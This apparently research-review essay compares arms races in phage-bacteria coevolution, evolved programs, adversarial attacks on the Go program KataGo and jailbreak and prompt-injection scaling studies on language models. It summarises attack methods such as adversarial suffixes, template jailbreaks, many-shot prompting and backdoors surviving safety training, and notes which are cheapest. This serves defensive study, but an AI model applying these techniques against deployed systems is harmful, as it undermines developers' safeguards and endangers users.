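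In 2021, Joshua Borin and colleagues trained phage lambda on *E. coli* for 28 days. According to *Coevolutionary phage training leads to greater bacterial suppression*, the trained phage suppressed bacteria about a thousandfold, for three to eight times as long as its untrained ancestor. Jdeed and colleagues report that resistant bacteria took 15 days or more to emerge with the trained phage, compared with three days with the untrained phage.

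Training the phage made it harder for the bacteria to evolve resistance. A single mutation could make them completely resistant to the untrained phage, but complete resistance to the trained phage took several. Mutations that gave any resistance to the trained phage were about a hundred times rarer and harmed the bacteria more. The phage also recombined with a gene from a defunct virus in the bacterium's genome, which doubled the phage's fitness.

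The trained phage had evolved to use OmpF as well as LamB. To find out whether that was the whole advantage, Borin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of bacterial suppression by phage cocktails*, compared three treatments that all exploited both receptors:

- a cocktail of two phages, each of which specialized in one receptor
- an early generalist, which they took from the training experiment on day 8, just after it had gained the second receptor
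- the trained phage, which came from the same population 20 days later.

The cocktail and the early generalist performed about equally well, suppressing bacteria roughly a hundredfold for four days. The trained phage did better than the cocktail for 15 days and wiped out the bacteria in three of five flasks, even though the cocktail flasks started with ten times as many phages. Bacteria escaped the cocktail by altering the transporter that lets lambda's DNA in, a defense the trained phage had already evolved to overcome.

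So the 20 extra days prepared the phage for a defense that the bacteria in the new flasks hadn't yet evolved. Luck matters too, since half of the trained phages the team compared in the 2021 experiment never evolved the ability to use the second receptor and improved only slightly.

### What the phage should train against

In Borin's experiments, the bacteria evolved along with the phage. A simpler method is to give the phage fresh, unevolved bacteria every day. Dennehy describes an experiment in which Φ2 evolved faster at the molecular level against coevolving bacteria than against a fixed strain, but faster evolution doesn't necessarily make a phage more useful.

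Ngiam, Weynberg and Guo (2024), in *Evolutionary and co-evolutionary phage training approaches enhance bacterial suppression*, compared training phages on a fixed host with letting phages and host coevolve. They trained a phage from wastewater on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, which causes serious hospital infections, for 30 days, with three replicates per method. The untrained phage suppressed the bacteria for about six hours, and phages trained on the fixed host suppressed them for 12. Phages from the coevolving cultures killed more slowly at first but then suppressed the bacteria for the rest of the 24-hour test, and the bacteria that survived them were less resistant.

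Ngiam and colleagues therefore recommend coevolution, but another of their tests favored the phage evolved on a fixed host. They purified one phage from each method and combined each with the original phage. The combination with the fixed-host phage suppressed bacteria for 11.9 hours, compared with 6.4 hours for the combination with the coevolved phage. The original phage alone lasted almost as long as the latter. The coevolved phage also produced fewer offspring per infected cell, 74 compared with 127. Some of the benefit of coevolution may depend on having a varied population of phages.

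Training against one opponent may not help against others. In *Experimental phage evolution results in expanded host ranges*, Ghatbale, Blanc and colleagues (2025) trained two phages on clinical strains of *Klebsiella* for 30 days, in six runs each, and then tested the evolved phages on 59 strains from patients.

| Phage | Strains it could kill before training | Range after training, across six runs | Runs in which the range grew | Runs in which it shrank |
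|---|---|---|---|---|
| APV | 27% | 17% to 61% | 4 | 2 |
| Ace | 42% | 31% to 59% | 3 | 2 |

Training thus made the phage less versatile in four of the 12 runs. When the team tested one trained version of each phage on antibiotic-resistant strains, the bacteria grew significantly less than with the untrained phage in 21 of 28 comparisons. The team had picked the versions that had diverged most, so this result shows what a developer can get by running several training experiments and choosing among the results, not what a typical run produces.

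Training can also push the defender toward a resistance that creates a new weakness. In *Combining Evolutionary Steering and Coevolutionary Phage Training to Generate Predictable Phage-Antibiotic Synergy*, Lahoud, Labador and colleagues (2026) studied five *E. coli* strains with partial or complete resistance to trained lambda. All five had mutations affecting *lpcA*, a gene the cell needs to build its outer surface, and were easier to kill with the antibiotics erythromycin and rifampicin. A strain resistant to untrained lambda was no easier to kill with these drugs than the original bacteria. The team correctly predicted from the damage to the cell surface that two other antibiotics would also work better.

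They then trained lambda for 21 days with or without a low dose of erythromycin, using six populations for each treatment. Phages from the erythromycin cultures suppressed bacteria somewhat better on average, whether or not the drug was present in the later test, probably because more of them had gained the ability to use the second receptor. Lahoud and colleagues point out that bacteria eventually defeat even well-trained phages by accumulating enough fitness-reducing mutations to resist them. Training the attacker still delays resistance and leaves the defender with worse options, which may be enough for treatment if the patient's immune system can clear the remaining bacteria.

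### Limits as a guide to AI

None of these researchers measured an offense-defense slope. Most compared two or three conditions, and these often affected both bacteria and phages. The direction of an effect is therefore more informative than its size.

Evolution also has no foresight. Morgan and colleagues suggest that high migration reduced bacterial resistance because fast-growing strains with just enough resistance for the moment displaced strains whose broader resistance would have been useful later. A security team, by contrast, can prepare for an attack that nobody has tried yet and keep the defense ready until it is needed.

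Bacteria also can't deliberately share a useful mutation. In Harrison and colleagues' rich broth, such a mutation took about a week to spread because its carriers had to outgrow all the other bacteria. Genes do sometimes move between bacteria, and Koskella and Brockhurst cite evidence that mutations for phage resistance have spread this way in cyanobacteria, but cells don't direct these transfers to where they are needed. A software company can send the same patch to every customer in a day, although it may not be able to make them install it.

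Resistance to phages can also slow bacterial growth. Koskella and Brockhurst describe bacteria that evolved resistance in broth with no loss of fitness, while those that evolved it in soil lost 36%. Many software repairs have almost no effect on performance, so a maintainer can keep adding them long after a bacterium would have had to stop evolving resistance. Chatbot refusals are closer to the biological trade-off, because a chatbot that refuses more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones.

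These differences don't all favor defenders. Human attackers can plan ahead too, and once someone posts a working jailbreak online, others can copy it immediately. Attackers also risk less than phages, since an intruder who fails at one company can try another or come back next year with a better model. Security therefore has no close equivalent to the phage extinctions that make bacteria look so strong in these experiments.

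## Arms races between programs and game-playing agents

A researcher who simulates both sides of an arms race can set each side's effort exactly, save every generation and replay any attacker against any defender. But the researcher also makes up the rules of the contest, and the outcome may depend on them.

### Test cases that evolve

A sorting network is a fixed list of instructions, each of which compares two numbers and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. It must sort every possible input, and designers try to use as few comparisons as they can. The best known design for 16 numbers used 65 comparisons in 1962 and 60 in 1969.

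Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, tried to evolve sorting networks. Each population had 65,536 networks, and in every generation the half that sorted the most test inputs produced the next generation, with some mutation. The best network used 65 comparisons. Populations got stuck on decent designs that no small change could improve, and most of the tests soon became too easy to separate good networks from bad ones.

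Hillis then let the tests evolve as well. Each test set, or parasite, contained 10 to 20 inputs and scored a point for every input that its opposing network failed to sort. Whenever a flawed design became common, tests that exposed the flaw spread, so the population of networks couldn't settle on that design. The best network now had 61 comparisons, one more than the record low.

Here the attackers improved the defenders, which is also the aim of adversarial training. The single best network from each method is weak evidence of how large the benefit usually is, and Hillis gave every network the same 32 opening comparisons, taken from known designs. Sorting also suits the defender unusually well, because a network that sorts all 65,536 sequences of sixteen zeros and ones will sort any sixteen values. It can therefore reach the full coverage that Garfinkel and Dafoe's models require for defense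 to win at high effort.

### Cycling, forgetting and disengagement

Strong selection on both sides often produces no lasting progress. In *Rules of Engagement*, Cartlidge (2004) attributes this to the fact that a program's score in coevolution depends entirely on the opponents it happens to face.

One result is cycling, in which each side keeps switching to whatever beats the other's current strategy, as in fluctuating selection. Another is forgetting. Once an attack has disappeared, a defense against it no longer improves a program's score, so mutations can erase the defense, and the attack works again if it returns. Rosin's remedy was a "hall of fame" that keeps the best program from every generation as a permanent opponent. This prevents forgetting, but as the hall grows, current opponents make up a smaller share of the tests, which weakens selection for adapting to them.

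The third failure, disengagement, happens when one side wins every contest. All the losers then have the same score, as do all the winners, so selection can't favor better programs on either side. McLean and colleagues' slow prey were close to this point, because a little more speed hardly improved their chance of escape.

*Caring versus Sharing* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2003) demonstrated disengagement with a simple game. Each player is a string of 100 digits, all zeros at the start, and the player with more ones wins. There are 25 hosts and 25 parasites, and each plays five random opponents per generation. A mutated digit becomes a one 50% of the time in hosts but 75% of the time in parasites, so parasites improve more easily.

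In a typical run, the parasites pulled completely ahead of the hosts around generation 250, and the two sides stayed disengaged for about 250 generations. Both got worse during that time, drifting toward the levels that mutation alone produces (about 50 ones for hosts and 75 for parasites).

Cartlidge found that a higher mutation rate for both hosts and parasites led to more disengagement, because it magnified the parasites' existing advantage. Stronger selection on the parasites had the same effect.

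### Weakening the parasite

Cartlidge and Bullock's solution was to stop rewarding parasites for winning as often as possible. They took the idea from nature, where, as Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002), point out, a cold virus spreads better if its host stays active and sociable. Let x be a parasite's score divided by the best parasite's score in that generation. Its chance of reproducing then depends on

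f = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

which is highest when x = λ. With λ = 1, the best parasite has the highest fitness, as usual. With λ = 0.75, the ideal parasite wins three-quarters as often as the best one, and with λ = 0.5 the best parasite gets no credit at all.

With λ = 0.75, the two sides stayed engaged for the whole run, and the hosts reached about 90 ones. Hosts that faced random parasites instead of evolving ones averaged about 60. The hosts therefore progressed less against an opponent that always won than against random tests, and much more against one that sometimes lost. Lowering λ after the sides had disengaged did not bring them back together, so the change had to come early.

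Using weaker parasites also has a drawback. Cartlidge ran a version in which members of one population played each other, so neither side could get too far ahead. The average player then reached 99.1 ones with λ = 1, 94.8 with λ = 0.75 and 75.1 with λ = 0.5. Defenders improve most against the strongest attackers, as long as the defenders can still win sometimes.

Cartlidge also tested the method on networks that sort 13 numbers, with 30 runs per setting. Weakened parasites produced better networks than full-strength ones. When opponents were paired at random, the difference was largest in small populations, where disengagement is most likely. Cartlidge calls these results suggestive because it is hard to confirm that disengagement was the cause in such a complex problem.

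Disengagement is less of a risk for a security team than for a simulated host. Even if every attack succeeds, the team can study how one worked and repair the flaw, whereas simulated evolution selects only on the score. The risk is more plausible when attacking and defending language models train together and are rewarded only for winning.

### Digital organisms and Core War

Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, used a system called Avida to study digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. According to *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities*, a parasite in Avida can infect a host only if both perform at least one of the same logical tasks, and it then takes some of the host's processor time. A host can therefore become resistant by performing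 tasks that few parasites can.

Zaman and colleagues found that coevolution with parasites led to more complex traits and more evolvable genomes. Evolutionary potential, which was treated as fixed in the earlier examples, can thus increase during an arms race. Complexity rose partly because, under Avida's rules, a new task can also be a defense.

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer. They take turns executing one instruction each and can overwrite each other's code. The last one still running wins. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and modify warriors, while a search procedure kept the best of each behavioral type. In each round, the search looked for a warrior that could beat the winners of all previous rounds, which stayed unchanged.

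To measure generality, they tested the resulting warriors against warriors written by people. Single-round searches produced specialists that together beat or tied 283 of 294 human warriors (96%), but any single specialist beat only about 28%. With more rounds against a growing set of opponents, warriors became more general. Separate runs also converged on similar behavior, though not necessarily similar code.

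Core War has no fixed attacker or defender. In contests that have them, a gap like the one between 96% and 28% would favor an attacker who can try many specialists against one system. The steady gain in generality is weaker evidence that arms races naturally escalate, because Kumar and colleagues kept every old winner in the contest to prevent cycling.

### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

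In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and they capture enemy groups by surrounding them completely. KataGo, an open-source program, learned Go mostly by playing against itself. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and the amount of search is measured in visits. Its late-2023 version was superhuman with 64 visits per move.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary program trained solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the copy's neural network to predict its replies. Trained with a tenth as much compute as KataGo, it won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and still won 72% when KataGo used ten million.

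The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group. KataGo misjudges how vulnerable the ring is, and the adversary surrounds and captures it. The team's Go expert learned to do this without a computer and beat several superhuman programs.

Amateurs can easily learn to defend against this cyclic attack, so it seemed likely that a superhuman program could too. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses by training new adversaries against each.

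From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of the program's practice games from positions based on an adversary's attack. The resulting program could beat that adversary, but not new ones. In February 2024 the developer added positions from two of the new attacks, but Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary that beat the updated program.

For the second defense, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The third defense replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighborhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained this program from scratch, and it reached the level of top human players. The table shows each attacker's total training compute as a share of the defender's.

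| Defense | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's share of compute | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| None | 10 million | 10% | 72% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds, new adversary | 512 | 5% | 81% |
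| Nine rounds, final adversary | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| Nine rounds, final adversary | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

All but one of the new attacks in the table were variations on the ring. People find the differences subtle and the variations no harder to defend against, but what KataGo learned from one variation didn't carry over reliably to the next. The exception, the attack in the 91% row, tricks KataGo into giving away two stones in a position where the rules then forbid it to recapture.

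The transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. The 467% figure is a misleading measure of the compute needed to attack the transformer, since most of it went into training the original adversary. Adapting that adversary to the transformer took about 410 GPU-days, less than the 563 used to train the transformer.

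### How cheap the attacks were

The small percentages in the table are also easy to misread, because most of KataGo's compute went into learning to play Go. The program from the nine-round defense had used about 28,300 processor-days in total, but only about 6,600 of those came after the undefended version. The new adversary that won 81% of its games used 1,401 processor-days, which is 5% of the program's total but 21% of what the defense added. The final adversary used more compute than the defense had.

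Within the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them, so each attack needed relatively little compute to fix once found. The attackers won because they moved last, against a program that could no longer change. A developer who kept responding could repair the program after each new attack, although each attack might work for a while first.

Over the nine rounds, given enough search, each new KataGo generally beat all the earlier adversaries, and each new adversary generally beat the earlier KataGos, so the rounds don't show cycling or forgetting. In a time-shift assay this would look like a healthy arms race. The assay would not reveal that a newly trained adversary could win 81% of its games, because it includes only opponents that have already evolved.

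These experiments don't measure an offense-defense slope, but one comparison suggests it is well below 1. Between May 2023 and May 2024, KataGo's total training compute rose by 60%. The adversary for the later version used only 9% more compute than the adversary for the earlier version, yet its win rate at 4,096 visits was 75%, compared with 47% for the earlier adversary. However, only a small part of KataGo's training targeted the weakness, the adversaries followed different training schedules, and two points can't establish a trend.

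More search during play helped the defender. The new adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, though the final adversary from the nine rounds did much better. A 4% chance of losing to such a weak player might be acceptable in a tournament, but an attacker who played a hundred independent games would have a 98% chance of winning at least one.

### Capability and robustness

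KataGo shows that a system can be far better than any human on average and still have a weakness that an amateur wouldn't have. Playing strength measures how well a program does against opponents who are trying to play good Go. An attacker looks for the positions where the program does worst, and self-play may never produce them. A developer therefore can't infer robustness from average performance. Capability still helps with defense, since extra search made every version harder to beat.

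Training for robustness may also reduce ordinary playing strength. At 4,096 visits, the original undefended KataGo beat the version from the nine-round defense in 66% of games. Tseng and colleagues had expected no fundamental trade-off between robustness and strength in Go, so the weaker play may reflect their choice to play 18% of the practice games against a weak and peculiar opponent.

The researchers chose Go because they expected it to favor the defender. An attacker can make only legal moves, the rules settle who won, and the defender starts out far stronger than any human. A chatbot, by contrast, has to handle almost any text, and people may disagree about whether a given answer is harmful. If defense fails in Go, defending chatbots could well be harder.

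However, defenders have some options outside games that they lack in these experiments. KataGo can't refuse to play a suspicious opponent, limit the number of games or ask a person to check a move. The adversaries could also practice against an exact copy for as long as their compute lasted, with no risk of getting caught. Keeping the system private would help less than it seems, because attacks can transfer between systems. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer program at 512 visits.

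## Experiments that scale attack and defense compute

The Go experiments gave only two data points for guessing an offense-defense slope. To measure one properly, researchers need many versions of a model with different amounts of defensive training, and an attack whose budget they can raise step by step.

This work began with image classifiers. According to Howe and colleagues, Debenedetti and colleagues (2023) and Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) fitted scaling laws to adversarially trained classifiers and concluded that scale alone would not solve the problem of adversarial attacks. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) quotes the researcher Nicholas Carlini's summary of the field: "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere." It also describes AdvXL, a 2024 project whose best model had about a billion parameters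 and trained on about five billion examples. The model labeled 83.9% of ordinary test images correctly. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range, accuracy fell to 71%, which was still more than ten percentage points better than earlier work.

### Attack against defense compute in language models

Howe and colleagues used ten Pythia models, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. Six of their seven tasks are binary classification: spotting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, picking the more helpful of two conversations, picking the more harmless of two conversations, checking whether two passwords match, and comparing the lengths of two words. In the seventh, the model has to refuse harmful requests. They preferred classification because it is clear whether an attack worked, and because even tiny models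 can do most of these tasks. An attack counts as a success only if the model answered correctly before it and wrongly after it.

All three attacks add a short string to the end of the text. One tries random strings. Another uses gradients to improve its string step by step, which requires access to the model's parameters. The third searches for a string using only the model's outputs.

Without defensive training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on word lengths.

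Attack compute had a much steadier effect. If p is the success rate and A the attacker's compute, the results roughly follow

p / (1 − p) = (A / A₀)^a

where A₀ is the compute at which half the attacks succeed. While p is small, it grows as A^a, so with a = 1 an attacker who doubles a small budget doubles the success rate. Now suppose that adversarial training with compute D divides the odds on the left by D^d. To restore them, the attacker has to multiply A by D^(d/a). The offense-defense slope is then d/a, which is below 1 if attack compute moves the odds faster than training compute does.

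Howe and colleagues defended the classifiers by training them in rounds. In each round they attacked 200 examples, added the results to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from ordinary data. They strengthened the attack from round to round. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it under 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary text held steady or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds, but each round took so much more compute that they used more in total.

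They then measured how much compute the gradient attack needed to reach a 2% success rate on a single input after each amount of training. These measurements gave the slopes below 1 mentioned in the first section, which they plot as lines without giving values. Howe and colleagues suggest that if larger models keep shifting the lines toward the defender, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more compute than defending it.

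Part of that shift occurs simply because larger models take more compute to run. Suppose a model is m times larger but needs the same number of training rounds and attack steps to reach the same result. Attack compute A and defense compute D then both rise m-fold. If A = c × D^s, the constant c rises by a factor of m^(1−s). With s = 0.5, a hundredfold larger model raises c tenfold, even though it learns no better from attacks than the small one. The attacker does need the extra compute, unless they can find a working string on a small model and reuse it on the large one.

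### Attacks the training did not include

Developers rarely know in advance which attack they will face. Training against the gradient attack also protected models of every size against the weaker search attack. Training against random strings helped much less. It lowered the gradient attack's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and it helped large models even less.

Howe and colleagues also moved the string elsewhere in the text. When it came 90% of the way through instead of at the end, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it came at the very start, no model of any size was reliably protected. That test took a lot of compute, so they ran it with only one random seed, and its result is less certain than the others. The slope was also worse for the defender when the attack differed from the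 one used in training. A developer who doubles spending on training against known attacks may therefore gain very little against a slightly different one.

### Defense compute against the developer's budget

In October 2026, Canale used Howe and colleagues' data in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* to study how the compute needed for adversarial training grows with the number of parameters, N. The result sounds much better for defenders. Canale registered the analysis publicly before looking at any outcome, so he or she could not have chosen the method to get a striking answer.

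The main analysis covers the spam task, eight Pythia models from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and two training runs per size. The target was to hold the success rate of a 128-step gradient attack to 10% or less at two successive checks, with ordinary accuracy within two percentage points of its starting value. All 16 runs reached it, and the compute they needed grew as

N^0.60

with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. Pythia models all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so their pretraining compute grows in proportion to N. Adversarial training therefore fell as a share of pretraining, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

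Three of the tasks gave similar or lower exponents: 0.35 for film reviews, 0.40 for passwords and 0.49 for word lengths, though the last was too uncertain for Canale to classify. The exponent also stayed below 1 when the target was changed to 5% or 20%. A more serious problem is that Howe and colleagues gave small models up to 60 rounds and large ones as few as five. The attacks on small models therefore grew stronger more slowly, which probably made their training appear to need more compute and made the exponent too low. Among the four smallest models, which all had the same number of rounds, the exponent was 0.25, but the interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, was too wide to be conclusive.

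The exponent also depends on the training method. After training against random strings, no model reached the 10% target against the gradient attack, so there was no finite amount of compute to measure. In a separate experiment, Canale planted a backdoor (a hidden behavior triggered by a secret phrase) in Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. A defender who knew the phrase could remove the backdoor with 128 to 256 training examples. When the defender didn't know the phrase, safety training failed to remove the backdoor at four of the five sizes.

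### Why the two results are compatible

Howe and colleagues compare the defender's compute with the attacker's for a fixed model. Canale compares the defender's compute with the developer's pretraining compute as the model grows. The table shows what each finding implies for a hundredfold increase, using an illustrative slope of 0.5 for the first row.

| Change | Pretraining compute | Adversarial training compute | Attack compute for the same success rate |
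|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, 100 times more adversarial training | × 1 | × 100 | × 10 |
| Model 100 times larger, trained to the same target | × 100 | × 16 | × 100 |

In the second row, adversarial training compute falls to about a sixth of its former share of pretraining compute. The last entry in that row follows from how Canale measured success. The attack always had 128 steps, and each step takes about a hundred times as much compute on a model a hundred times larger.

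If A grows in proportion to N while D grows as N^0.60, then A grows as D^1.67. The slope is therefore above 1 when the developer keeps enlarging the model and trains each version to the same standard, even though it is below 1 for any one model. The ends of Canale's interval give exponents of 1.3 and 2.4. This calculation leaves out the compute used to pretrain the larger model. Counting it as part of defense would bring the slope back to about 1, but developers mostly build larger models for other reasons, so they get this protection for little extra compute.

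### What a breach costs

Most jailbreak tests count attempts, which ignores how much compute each attempt uses. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) counted arithmetic operations instead in *Risk Under Pressure*. They ran three attacks on chatbots, using 200 harmful requests, ten random seeds and up to ten steps per request. One was a gradient attack, one had a second model rewrite the request after each failure, and one applied ready-made templates at random. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5, with compute in trillions of operations.

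| Attack | Compute to reach 50% success: 0.5B, 3B, 7B | Success after ten steps: 0.5B, 3B, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 20, 174, 400 | 99%, 81%, 73% |
| Rewriting | 16, 34, 39 | 99%, 97%, 97% |
| Templates | 8, 13, 23 | 99%, 98%, 94% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the compute needed to reach 50% success rose 20-fold for the gradient attack and 2.8-fold for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues describe final success as similar across model sizes, which is fair for templates but not for the gradient attack.

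Most of the 20-fold increase again comes from running a bigger model. The largest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest, so the attack needed only about a third more steps. The compute needed for templates grew much more slowly, partly because the count includes a judge model that grades every answer and stays the same size. At 7 billion parameters, templates reached 50% success with about a seventeenth of the compute the gradient attack used. An attacker would therefore choose templates, and the growing compute needed for the gradient attack doesn't protect against them.

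Attackers can also save compute against a large target by optimizing their strings on a smaller model. Strings optimized on the 0.5-billion-parameter model worked on 15% of requests to a newer model with 8 billion parameters. Success rose quickly and then leveled off, even with more compute spent on the small model. Reusing strings therefore took little compute but had limited success, at least with one small model and ten steps.

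More training didn't always make a model harder to break. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter model Tulu 3 at four stages of training. Template attacks succeeded every time against the untuned model, but only 50% of the time after it was trained on example conversations. The success rate then rose to 67% after training on people's preferences and 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. These later stages added optimization pressure, but mostly toward making the model useful.

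Extra reinforcement learning for safety lowered the rewriting attack's success rate against Qwen3 from 98% to 75%, but raised the gradient attack's from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues think the results differed because the training used ordinary language, while gradient attacks produce strings that look nothing like it.

### Thinking longer before answering

Developers can also use more compute when the model answers, by letting a reasoning model write more intermediate steps before its final answer. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this makes two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. They did no adversarial training for these tests.

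In one group of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it give a particular wrong answer. Larger attacks worked more often, but for any fixed size of attack, the attacker's success rate tended toward zero as the model's reasoning got longer. The same happened in most tests where a web page contained malicious instructions.

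However long the model thought, an automated attacker that could rephrase requests for harmful information usually succeeded within a few attempts. Many of these requests also have harmless uses, and the attacker often found a wording that the model could answer without clearly breaking the rules. More thinking helps a model apply a rule correctly, but it can't determine the right response when the rule is unclear about the case.

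Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of thinking without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts to get a forbidden answer at the lowest level, close to 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had succeeded at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Going from the lowest level to the highest therefore roughly halved an attempt's chance of success, which is useful, but attacks still succeeded far more often than the near-zero rates on arithmetic. The levels aren't units of compute, so these results can't be used to calculate how quickly attack success falls as compute increases.

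This protection uses extra compute on every answer, including answers to people who mean no harm, whereas adversarial training mostly uses compute once. Attackers can also try to shorten the model's reasoning. One such attack worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A developer could detect this attack by watching for unusually short reasoning.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated OpenAI's experiment on 12 open models, letting them reason for between 100 and 16,000 tokens. When reasoning went from the shortest to the longest setting, one model, QwQ-32B, went from ignoring injected instructions about 35% of the time to 75%, and from protecting a secret in its prompt about 60% of the time to 80%. Longer reasoning brought no clear gain on harmful requests, as OpenAI had also found.

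The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues looked at the reasoning instead of the answer. Another model's reasoning was free of the injected task about 90% of the time at 100 tokens, but less than 20% of the time at 16,000. Their explanation is that every extra token is another chance for something harmful to appear, just as every extra attempt gives an attacker another chance to succeed.

Whether this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A password that appears in visible reasoning is leaked even if the final answer omits it. An injected instruction that appears in the reasoning but that the model doesn't follow may do no damage. Hiding the reasoning solves only part of the problem, because some models use tools while they reason, and an attacker may be able to trigger a harmful action before there is an answer to check.

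### Why thinking helps some models more than others

Zaremba and colleagues had less success with altered images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, note that more thinking reduced the attack success rate against OpenAI's model only from 46% to 39%. They suspect that reasoning can't protect a model that has misread the input. If so, extra thinking should help most in models that adversarial training has already made fairly robust.

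To test this, they altered images so that models would misname an object's color, shape or texture. They added computation crudely, by putting a correct written description in the prompt, repeating it up to five times, and telling the model to trust it over the image. The table shows the average number of steps a gradient attack needed, with a limit of 100.

| Earlier adversarial training | No description | Description once | Description five times |
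|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The attacker's work rose 2.5-fold against the heavily trained model but only 1.2-fold against the untrained one. However, most of the improvement came from the first copy of the description. The table is therefore stronger evidence that robust models can use a good instruction than that more compute keeps helping them.

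Their other tests come closer to ordinary reasoning. On 200 altered photographs, reasoning before answering raised the heavily trained model's accuracy from 62% to 73%. The untrained model's accuracy rose from 38% to 44.5%, which was not significant at the 1% level McDonald and colleagues set. A 20-billion-parameter reasoning model gained little from thousands of extra tokens until the researchers adversarially trained the part that processes images.

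If this holds more widely, a developer shouldn't treat training compute and answer-time compute as substitutes, because each makes the other more valuable. Measuring the gains from scaling one while holding the other near zero would then underestimate what the defender can do. However, McDonald and colleagues mostly tested small models on images, and adversarial training can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

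### Laws for attempts and examples

Attackers can most easily scale the number of attempts. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Hughes and colleagues in which success followed a power law in the number of jailbreak attempts. Differences between targets can produce such a law, as explained in the first section. Canale also cites a preprint that found either a polynomial or an exponential law, depending on whether the prompt contained an injection, with similar trends in models from 3 to 70 billion parameters.

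An attacker can instead make a single prompt longer by filling it with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Anil and colleagues found that this attack also follows a power law, in the number of examples. Unusually, larger models were easier to attack. According to Canale's review, they needed fewer examples, probably because they are better at picking up a pattern from their prompt. Howe and colleagues note that it is unclear how much of the danger comes from the number of examples and how much from the length of the prompt.

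*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) extends this to prompts with images. Its formula predicts success from the number of harmful examples, their share of all examples, the strength of any alteration, and how many kinds of harm they cover. The formula combines these into a score and converts it to a probability with an S-shaped curve. When fitted to one set of combinations of these factors, it accurately predicted success on others the researchers had held out. A defender could use such a curve to decide where to cap prompt length or how many suspicious examples to allow, at least until attackers change the format.

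### The gap between attacker and target

Attackers also improve when they get better models. Panfilov and colleagues removed the safety training from 22 open models and had them attack 29 targets, in more than 600 pairings. The attacking models used four methods of persuading or misleading a chatbot in ordinary language, with up to 25 attempts per request. The team measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

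Better models were better attackers and also harder targets. What predicted success was the gap between the two. Let the odds of a model be its share of right answers on the exam divided by its share of wrong ones. For the typical target, the success rate p followed

p / (1 − p) = 0.45 × (attacker's odds / target's odds)^1.73

When attacker and target are equally capable, the formula gives a success rate of 31%. Panfilov and colleagues used it to forecast how well human attackers would do as models improve, assuming a human would score 89.8% on the exam.

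| Target's exam score | Predicted success of a human attacker |
|---|---|
| 62% | 89% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |

If progress multiplies both sides' odds by the same factor, the formula predicts no change in attack success, so such progress would favor neither attackers nor targets. But a deployed model stays the same while attackers move on to newer ones, so a company that leaves an old model in service becomes more vulnerable to attack. If a target and its attacker both score 62%, and the attacker then switches to a model that scores 80%, predicted attack success rises from 31% to 68%.

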